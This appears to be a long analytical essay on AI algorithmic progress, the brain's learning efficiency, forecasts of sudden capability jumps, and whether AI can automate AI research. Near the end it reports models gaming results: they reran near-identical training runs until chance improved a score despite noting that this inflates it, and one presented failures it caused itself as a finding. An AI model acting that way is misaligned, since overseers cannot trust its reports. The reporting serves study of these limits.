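The rate also depends on whether a study looks at the best models or at models trained with less compute that are catching up with them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. But over roughly the same period, the least compute a major developer used to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, or 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. For the best models, training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance.

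*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found even less change. It estimated the highest score models could reach with a given amount of pretraining computation, then checked whether later models exceeded this limit. The limit was mostly stable on four of six benchmarks, but it kept rising in mathematics. A developer seeking the best score from a fixed amount of pretraining may therefore have gained much less than the highest estimates of algorithmic progress suggest.

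### Two changes that matter more at scale

The rate Ho and colleagues found compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced this gain.

The researchers first ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They tested changes to a small transformer, such as different optimizers (the rules for adjusting parameters) and different ways of representing word order. Most changes reduced the computation needed by less than half. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so some of them overlap.

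The researchers took estimates for three other improvements from earlier studies. Mixtures of experts, which are networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, gave about a twofold gain, better data up to threefold, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6-fold. These raised the total to about 76-fold and left a 290-fold gap.

Most of the rest may come from changes that help more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. By their fitted curves, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. Later refinements to the transformer helped about equally at every size they tested.

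The other change that depends on scale is the Chinchilla rule, which is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion. An earlier rule, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, put most additional computation into parameters. The two rules give similar results in small training runs, but the earlier one wastes more computation as runs grow.

Extending these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352-fold, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. Because these gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total.

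Much of what looked like steady invention could therefore be the growing benefit of a few old inventions. Even if nobody had improved on the original transformer, its advantage over the LSTM would have grown every year as training runs got larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs. The same series doesn't improve at all compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays constant at twofold.

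The 3,360-fold total is very uncertain because the experiments used at least 10,000 times less computation than the 2023 models. If the difference between the two fitted exponents is up to 25 percent larger or smaller, the total could be between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. Ho calls the extrapolation heroic, though he accepts that scale explains part of his original result. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the paper may understate the role of scale. It cites studies that estimate the gain from mixtures of experts at 7-fold or 20-fold instead of twofold, and find that the gain rises with computation.

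Small experiments can easily miss an invention that helps only at scale. This weakens Cannell's argument that the AI industry would already have found signs of a much better way to learn. It does not support Byrnes's view much, because the algorithm he expects would work on very little hardware.

### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes relies on Gundlach and colleagues for his account of progress since 2018. He thinks the core learning methods, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. He allows threefold for mixtures of experts, at most 1.5-fold for the other refinements in their paper, and another twofold for improvements the paper leaves out.

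He puts everything else into four groups. The first is inventions that make it practical to process long texts, but he does not know how to measure their value. The second is tuning training for particular hardware, which he thinks can bring only limited gains because nobody can use more than 100 percent of a chip. The third is better data, which reduces the computation needed to reach a benchmark score, though he cannot estimate by how much for the best models. The fourth, which he does not count as efficiency, includes reasoning and the ability to handle images.

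Byrnes thinks Amodei's figure of a fourfold improvement a year involves double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the time the chips spend waiting for each other cuts their useful work from 60 to 40 percent of the maximum. If engineers then restore it to 60 percent, Amodei might count a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider would see only that the company has more chips and uses them as well as before. Fourfold a year for seven years would be about 16,000-fold. Some commenters replied that Amodei was describing only the current rate, but Byrnes thinks Amodei's view still implies at least a 3,000-fold improvement over that period, which he finds unbelievable.

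Byrnes admits he has no experience training LLMs. His conclusion also supports his forecast of a sudden jump in AI abilities. If researchers quickly find most of the improvements available within one approach, a new approach could become very efficient soon after its discovery.

Byrnes tests his account against nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took 32 of Google's chips for a week and cost about $43,000. Nanochat takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100s and costs $73, about one six-hundredth as much. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6-fold, better learning methods 5-fold, tuning 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold.

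These numbers multiply to exactly 600 because he chose them to fit, not because he measured them. The comparison shows that his account is possible but does not rule out others. The comparison does limit the total gain. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, a 100-fold gain in seven years is about 1.9-fold a year, well below Amodei's guess and Ho's tenfold. But GPT-2's abilities are very basic, and nanochat does not measure progress in anything more difficult.

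### Reasoning training as efficiency

One commenter objected that reasoning training should be counted with the other efficiency gains. If reinforcement learning lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it, it has reduced the computation needed for that level of performance. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training computation, though they also use more computation for each answer. Epoch AI's index of AI abilities has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

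The commenter also questioned the distinction between data and algorithms. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go without human games, generated its own training data, but most people would credit its success to a better algorithm. Similarly, practice problems for reasoning models are useless without a method that can learn from them.

Byrnes answered that he had never meant to dismiss reasoning. He was examining two specific claims, and neither seems to include it, since Ho and colleagues measured only text prediction and Amodei discusses reasoning separately. That is a fair defense, but an estimate of how fast AI is improving overall should include reasoning training, so Byrnes's 30 percent a year is too low for that purpose.

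They also disagreed about distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. The commenter argued that it should produce a single jump in efficiency, not a continuing trend. Byrnes replied that the large models keep improving, so a small model of fixed size learns from better answers each year. The commenter largely accepted this. Distillation can therefore keep reducing the compute needed for an ability, but only once a larger model has that ability.

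### Better data

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of developers' gains come from better training data. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text dataset. They trained small models on combinations of recipes and datasets and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 dataset cut the computation needed 12-fold compared with the 2019 dataset, while the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold compared with the 2019 recipe.

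These gains come to 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold a year. If they were fully independent, using the new text and the new recipe together would cut the computation needed 44-fold over six years. Patel and Han measured a combined rate of 1.57-fold a year, which comes to only about 15-fold over the same period. They found that the two kinds of gain hardly interact, but that finding applies to test scores, so it does not justify multiplying the savings in computation.

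The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, draws on a much larger part of the web, and its developers trained a program to select the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from this selection because they have the capacity to learn from worse text too. Selection also cannot keep helping forever, since most of the collections come from the same crawl of the web. The experiment does not cover text written by experts or by other models, although companies now use such text heavily.

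In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach is more doubtful about the role of data quality. He points out that Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark with under 30 billion tokens, while GPT-2 itself probably processed about 100 billion. But GPT-2 was trained on a small collection of text repeated around ten times, so some of the saving came from having more unique text rather than better text. He estimates that better quality alone gives a two- to fourfold saving. He thinks data may matter more for specialized tests, such as advanced mathematics.

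### Whether models learn more from each example

Most of these gains are weak evidence about the human advantage in sample efficiency. Tuning software for a chip makes training cheaper without reducing the number of examples. Distillation reduces the training a small model needs, but the savings don't count the training its teacher model needed. Better text reduces the number of tokens a model needs, but it doesn't make the model better at learning, just as a better textbook wouldn't make a student better at learning.

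One of the two large gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified, the switch to the Chinchilla scaling rule, made sample efficiency worse. By the formulas in their paper, a model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP under the earlier rule would have about 50 billion parameters and use 43 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 3.2 billion parameters reaches the same loss with about 180 billion tokens. The switch cuts computation 3.7-fold but requires four times as much text.

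Patel claims in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that sample efficiency has barely improved. Ho's 2024 study offers only weak evidence on this claim. The researchers tried to split the gain from better algorithms into better use of data and better use of parameters, and most of it seemed to come from better use of data, but small changes to the method could reverse this result. An earlier study of image classifiers found instead that most progress came from better use of computation.

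The NanoGPT speedrun is a better test because it keeps the data fixed. Contestants race to train a small language model to a set loss on the same web text, using eight H100s. Gundlach finds that they have cut the time roughly 30-fold since the contest began in 2024. The starting recipe was similar to GPT-2's, so he spreads the gain over the seven years since 2019, or about 1.6-fold a year. Almost all of the gain came from doing fewer operations, not from using the chips better. The contest limits the model to about 124 million active parameters, so most of the saving probably came from training on fewer tokens.

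This is the clearest sign that Patel's claim is too strong, at least for small models. The gains looked similar in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which suggests that they don't depend entirely on the contest's model size. But contestants tune their programs for one dataset and one target, and the contest's founder expects some of the tricks to fail in larger models. The contest also measures only text prediction. Models' basic knowledge of the world has improved more slowly, judging by a gain of about one point over two years in the BabyLM Challenge, although that challenge's rules also became stricter.

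Progress has been faster outside language. Ho and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dorner, who compared reinforcement learning programs on Atari games and simulated physical tasks. The number of actions the programs needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months. One reason was the use of world models, which reduce the amount of real experience needed but require more computation. The methods that Kim and colleagues tested make a similar trade-off for text.

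## How many years of progress the advantage is worth

Suppose that training an AI takes a thousand times as much computation as the brain's way of learning would, and that better methods cut the computation threefold every year. The difference would disappear in a little over six years. The calculation works like compound interest, and its general form is:

years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth factor)

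The base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and the logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so the example gives 3 / 0.477, or 6.3 years.

| Gap | Growth of 1.3 times a year | Growth of 3 times a year | Growth of 20 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.8 years | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 26 years | 6.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 100,000 times | 44 years | 10.5 years | 3.8 years |

Each gap is GPT-6's estimated training compute divided by the high, central or low estimate of a lifetime of brain computation. The largest gap is also Forethought's original figure. The lowest growth rate is Byrnes's rate for core learning methods, from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The middle rate is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining, and the highest is Greenblatt's rate for AI progress as a whole.

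The number of years depends more on the growth rate than on the size of the gap. At the same growth rate (down a column), the largest gap takes five times as long to close as the smallest. The same gap (across a row) takes eleven times as long to close at the slowest rate as at the fastest.

### Algorithms alone or all progress

Greenblatt's rate is high partly because it includes larger training runs. In a 2025 comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he equated two years of AI progress with a gain of perhaps 400-fold in effective compute, or 20-fold a year. In his June 2025 post for Redwood Research, he used about 15-fold a year. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so better algorithms and data would account for the remaining fourfold or threefold yearly gain.

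The 2.3 years in the table are therefore how long ordinary progress would take to match a sudden thousandfold improvement in algorithms, not a forecast of when AI will learn as efficiently as a brain. After 2.3 years at Greenblatt's higher rate, training runs would be about 41 times larger, but algorithms would be only about 24 times better, so a thousandfold gap in efficiency would have shrunk to about 41-fold. Closing the whole gap with algorithms and data that improve fourfold a year would take five years.

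In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher guesses a rate of 20-fold a year, excluding gains from larger training runs. His range means that a thousandfold gap could take from 16 months to 10 years to close. But his rate is for catching up with existing AI, and developers have no model to copy here because no AI has yet matched the brain's efficiency at learning unfamiliar jobs.

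Forecasters have made large errors with this kind of conversion before. Cotra, in her 2020 forecast, and Tom Davidson, in a 2023 update, both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that the measured rate was 10.7-fold, from 3.6-fold growth in compute multiplied by a threefold gain from algorithms. The worst error was in algorithms, which they had expected to improve by about 30 percent a year. When another forecaster, John Crox, put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

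The corrected date matches what many forecasters now expect, but AGI by Byrnes's definition has not arrived, so nobody knows whether the date is right. The threefold rate also includes gains from larger training runs, which Byrnes would not count as better algorithms. His figure for core learning methods is the same 30 percent a year that put the original forecast dates so late. The broader rate is the right one for forecasting the best models' abilities, but estimating how well a small computer could learn requires a rate closer to Byrnes's.

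### From computation to ability

Greenblatt translates a thousandfold gain into what an AI can do by using standard deviations, which measure how far someone is from the average compared with how much people usually vary. In a profession of two million people whose abilities follow a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above average ranks about 50,000th. At three, the rank is about 2,700th, and at four it is about 63rd. Five standard deviations above average is slightly better than the best person in the profession.

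For AI near the top of the human range, Greenblatt expects each tenfold gain in effective compute from better algorithms to add about 1.2 standard deviations. He also expects it to let a company run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. A thousandfold gain would then add 3.6 standard deviations and allow 27 times as many copies at about twice the speed. A 100,000-fold gain would add 6 standard deviations.

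He guesses that the median employee at a leading AI company is about 1.5 standard deviations above the middle of the wider field. An AI as good as that employee would rise to 5.1 after a thousandfold gain, making it about as good as the best person in the field. An AI that started as good as the company's best few researchers, at about 4.5, would reach 8.1, far better than anyone.

His figure comes partly from exams. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher, although the difference ranged from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.9 on a calculus exam. Each new version of OpenAI's early reasoning models also gained about one standard deviation in programming contests, probably with about ten times as much effective compute for reinforcement learning as the version before.

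Comparisons between people give a much higher figure. A brain 12 percent larger goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher, and extrapolating to a brain ten times as large gives an IQ about 6 standard deviations higher. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that small differences between brains can separate a great physicist from an Einstein, so brains may improve faster with scale than transformers do. Both arguments extrapolate far from small differences, and larger brains may also have other advantages, such as better health. Greenblatt gives the brain-size comparison little weight, but it raises his estimate somewhat.

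### AlphaGo Zero's climb through the human range

Greenblatt's estimate for AlphaGo Zero is also high. He used a published chart, which shows its rating rising from 2,400 to 4,000 between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. A rating of 2,400 is roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player, and 4,000 is somewhat above the best. He estimates that this was a gain of 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the computation, or about 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase.

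He lowers this to between 2 and 4, because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. Training programs usually make smaller parameter changes toward the end, which often improves performance quickly. A small network may also reach a given rating with little computation and then stop improving. The final AlphaGo Zero was larger and seems to have needed more computation to reach the same ratings.

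AlphaGo Zero also benefited a lot from looking ahead through possible moves during play. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) gives AlphaGo Zero's final rating as 5,185 with this search and 3,055 with the network alone. Greenblatt thinks the gain without search might be closer to one standard deviation for every tenfold increase in compute, about the same as he found for language models.

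Research on similar programs supports using logarithms, at least for board games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that programs that learned the game Hex gained about the same number of rating points each time their training compute grew tenfold, whatever the board size. But rating points depend on who beats whom, so this result does not show how the gain would compare with the spread of human ability.

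The difference between these figures greatly affects how quickly AI would pass through the human range. Going from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the middle, to a level three standard deviations beyond the best human is a gain of 5.5 standard deviations. Greenblatt estimates that a program like AlphaGo Zero would need 30 to 300 times as much compute for this gain. At 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, it would need about 40,000 times as much. If effective compute grows 20-fold a year, the gain would take one to two years on the first estimate and three and a half on the second.

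### A weak, expensive first version

Greenblatt thinks a brain-like method would improve over years in the same way. He expects the first useful version to need perhaps a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. Using the central estimate for the brain, that is 10^27 FLOP, about as much as GPT-6's training used. Only a company with an enormous data center could run it, and researchers would have to make the method a thousand times more efficient to match the brain. If efficiency tripled every year, that would take 6.3 years, although AI that could do the research itself might shorten this.

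Greenblatt gives about a 3 percent chance that a small team will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in less than two weeks, with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips and before a larger group builds powerful AI. This estimate assumes that other groups are not holding back for a long period, for example because of regulation. He gives a 10 percent chance of a smaller surprise, a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He does not assume that LLMs will reach AGI unaided, and gives them only about a 65 percent chance of being the main route even if AGI arrives before 2035.

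A simple idea can still take years to work well. In a 2026 conversation that Patel published as *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt said that training GPT-3 to reason step by step would probably have produced interesting results in mathematics if done well and at a large enough scale. Many researchers were trying to improve reasoning in 2022, but they had to get a lot of details right, and bugs and limited compute slowed their experiments.

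Go partly supports his view that a version needing much more computation comes first. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, which by a rough measure of computation learned about 50 times more efficiently than ELF, an earlier program based on AlphaZero. But the earlier, less efficient programs were already better than any human. The example therefore shows that large gains in efficiency can follow a breakthrough, but it doesn't show that the first version has to be weak.

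### Almost finished before it looks useful

Byrnes expects 0 to 30 person-years of research between the new method's first impressive results and superintelligence. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He says *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, allows millions of person-years for the same step. He does not rule out a single training run reaching both the first impressive results and superintelligence within the same week.

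His main reason is that LLMs gain useful abilities early by imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can invent one, as children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but an LLM trained without any grammatical text would not. Byrnes thinks any flaw that kept a brain-like system from becoming superintelligent would probably also keep it from using language or doing intellectual work that LLMs can't do. Researchers would therefore have solved nearly every problem before the system looked useful. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

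Greenblatt replied that developers could combine the new method with imitation. They might use 10^26 FLOP to train it on the best human data, which would make an early version useful sooner. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way of understanding. If Alice automatically repeated whatever Bob said in the same situation, she would be less likely to notice that she had not understood him. Byrnes still thinks it helps to predict what Bob would say, but he distinguishes that from copying him.

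Another commenter pointed out that evolution builds brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful when it appears. If the brain's algorithm needed 20 separate ideas, a system with half of them should already do something. Someone replied by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine from simpler machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. So the brain's gradual evolution doesn't guarantee that researchers will progress gradually, though they could choose to copy a simpler brain first.

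Byrnes compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Go does show how quickly a new method can overtake an old one. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero passed the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. Greenblatt objects that, contrary to what Byrnes expects, the comparison suggests LLMs would first automate a large share of human work, and a new method would then overtake the best humans after a year or two on vast amounts of hardware.

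The conversion formula shows how unusual Byrnes's forecast is. If the first impressive version were a thousand times less efficient than the brain, closing the gap in two years would require a 32-fold improvement each year from algorithms alone. Byrnes would reject the assumption of a thousandfold gap, since he expects the method to be efficient almost as soon as it works. In February 2026 he added that a method with cheap training runs would let researchers test ideas much faster than they can with LLMs. That would help, but his estimate of person-years covers only the last stage of a project whose central idea nobody has found. AI's development so far supports Greenblatt's view more than Byrnes's.

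Even gradual improvement could look sudden to people outside the field. A new method gets little attention until it does something LLMs can't, which gets harder as LLMs improve. Researchers might improve a method in small experiments for ten years and pass the best LLMs only in the tenth. Greenblatt would then be right that the research advanced gradually, but most people outside the field would have as little warning as Byrnes expects.

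### When growth slows

The formula assumes a constant growth rate, but growth depends partly on how quickly companies can build data centers and chip factories. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a data center takes one to two years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI's plans imply capacity growth of about 2.5-fold a year through 2027, down from threefold between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and thinks this contribution could end after 2027. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and algorithms still improved fourfold a year, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take three years instead of 2.3.

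Slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks AI can complete and assumes that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. If effective compute behaved the same way, growth of 20-fold a year would fall to about 4.5-fold, and a thousandfold gain would take 4.6 years. The model leaves out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more compute.

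Forethought estimates that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP instead of growing, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months since 2017 rather than every 7. At the slower rate, a thousandfold gap would take almost 11 years to close. Even this may be optimistic, because nearly all of the gain that didn't depend on larger runs came from the switch to transformers, which nobody can repeat.

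AI could also raise the growth rate. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, August 2026) found no clear acceleration in public records of algorithm improvements, including the NanoGPT speedrun, although LLMs had contributed to some of the records. But discovery had clearly sped up in mathematics and in the search for software vulnerabilities. METR, which studies AI abilities, found the lack of acceleration in algorithms puzzling because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January that AI improved on the best known results for all five optimization problems they tried, using very little computation. Public records may miss what companies do internally, but so far they don't justify using a faster rate.

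### When a new method leaves the trend

A gap in computation can't be converted into years if more computation would never close it. Byrnes expects that no amount of computation would enable LLMs to build a billion-dollar company. Developers could still add the missing ability with a new method, but the formula can't be used to predict when they will find one.

Alexander roughly estimates that wait in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Transformers appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives even odds of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives even odds within 16 years and a 25 percent chance within about five. Each estimate rests on a single past interval,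 which is very little evidence, and a new method might not be the brain-like one that Byrnes has in mind.

Alexander also argues that a new method would probably continue the existing trend. In the past, new methods became useful when older ones stopped improving with scale, and progress then continued at about the same rate. This is a reasonable default, but it assumes the new method would be only slightly better at first, and a method as efficient as the brain would start far above the trend.

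Such a method could also be scaled up on existing hardware. Alexander points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies have now built the data centers. If GPT-6 took 10^27 FLOP and 100 days to train, the same chips could perform a human lifetime's 10^24 FLOP in about two and a half hours. That would require an algorithm that can use all the chips at once, whereas a child has to learn one day after another. Byrnes expects the work to divide well enough for training to take a couple of weeks.

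## Whether brain-level efficiency would change the pace much

A thousandfold gain in training efficiency would equal roughly two to six years of ordinary progress. But a company may not need that gain. If its models are good enough to sell as useful products and to speed up its own research, it can train them inefficiently now and look for better methods later.

Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he also claims a million-fold human advantage. He imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay for that education, because it would take most of a lifetime and the graduate could work on only one project at a time. An AI company can pay for it because it can train on thousands of chips at once and then run as many copies of the model as customers want.

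Accountants, analysts and programmers also spend much of their time on tasks that thousands of other people do, so companies can collect examples and train for those tasks directly. For less predictable jobs, Patel says, the companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

### The cost of one session

Suppose a company spends $2 billion to develop a model, about four times what it would have cost to rent the chips for Grok 4's final training run. If D is the development cost, N is the number of sessions in which customers use the model, and r is the cost of running one session, then:

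cost per session = D/N + r

The table shows the D/N part, first for today's methods and then for methods that make development a thousand times cheaper.

| Sessions | Development cost per session | With development a thousand times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $2,000 | $2 |
| 1 billion | $2 | 0.2 cents |
| 10 billion | 20 cents | 0.02 cents |
| 100 billion | 2 cents | 0.002 cents |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a session with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would bring in 36 cents. If there were 10 billion sessions, 20 cents from each would repay the development cost, leaving 16 cents for running the model and for profit. A thousandfold improvement in training efficiency would let the company cut the price of a session to about 16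 cents without reducing its profit per session. Customers would welcome a price cut of more than half, but it is far smaller than the improvement in training.

The result depends on the number of sessions. If a better model replaced this one after only a billion sessions, development would have cost $2 per session, more than five times the price. Developers can therefore afford wasteful training only for models that many people use, such as popular general-purpose ones.

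### Proofs from inefficient learners

In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as his example of a problem that money might not solve. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

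The proof is good evidence that a model can make up for inefficient learning with large amounts of computation. No person had found a proof in 167 years, even though people learn efficiently. Claude's method does not look efficient. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read and gave up after more than 250,000 pages.

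But *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how Alpöge steered Claude's search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Byrnes's example has failed, but his broader claim is about founding and running a company with no human help, and this proof had an expert guide and a perfect checker.

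Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so the model can't make up for a poor first idea with hundreds of tries. The analysis dates from April and includes only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, one would expect this pattern if companies were replacing efficient learning with computation wherever they could check the results.

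### Freelance projects and office tasks

Most paid work has no such checker. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

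This is the best evidence for the good-enough argument outside mathematics. The index covers 240 projects in 23 fields, so a company would have trouble raising its score by training for one narrow skill. Scores rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, while models still trained on vastly more text than any person reads. The remaining failures still matter to a customer, because at 41 percent more than half the projects fall short, and someone has to check every project to find out which.

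Epoch AI got a less favorable result when it tested models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

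Many of the mistakes were errors of judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still made a chart too cluttered to read, while a human designer made a simple one. The second mistake bears directly on sample efficiency, because the model did not learn from the examples what a designer would.

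Newer models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and missed the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so a model can evidently learn a game in fewer moves than a person without being a competent colleague.

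These results somewhat understate what AI can do, because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. It removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that leaves out such tasks will tend to show models failing everything. Two Claude models also reached the level of a contractor, though not an employee, at analyzing a data center. The 11 tasks come from one small organization, so they are a narrow sample of office work.

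The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests agree more than their headlines suggest. AI now does a good deal of paid work to a professional standard, and a good deal more that someone has to correct. AI this capable is good enough to sell, but the process still needs a person, which limits how much faster the work gets done.

### Can automated research find the better method?

The last part of the good-enough argument is a bet that inefficient learners can discover how to learn efficiently. One reader of Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website called this circular. Another replied that the search would take a lot of resources but involves no contradiction. The reply seems right, since evolution produced the brain by trial and error. It is still unclear how good today's models are at this kind of search.

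Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work. The estimate also doesn't measure how much faster the work went. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded in November that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. METR had found little sign of that change in the public records of better algorithms it examined in August.

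A direct test of invention gave a much weaker result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to match a recently published training method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each had to come up with an idea, program it, test it and improve it, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

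Fable 5's method did not help at all. Sol's produced 35 percent of the published gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it produced only 15 percent. Sol also seems to have adapted older methods instead of inventing one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning included the point that this would inflate the result. Researchers would have to check everything such a system reported, which would use up some of the time it saved.

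The experiment covers only one invention, and better models have appeared since. But the newer models did not match the published method either, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Models therefore still have difficulty carrying out a good idea, not just coming up with one.

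Patel thinks AI research suits the models' strengths better than this suggests. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and it can measure that without a new theory. A system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could find a lot. He reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did.

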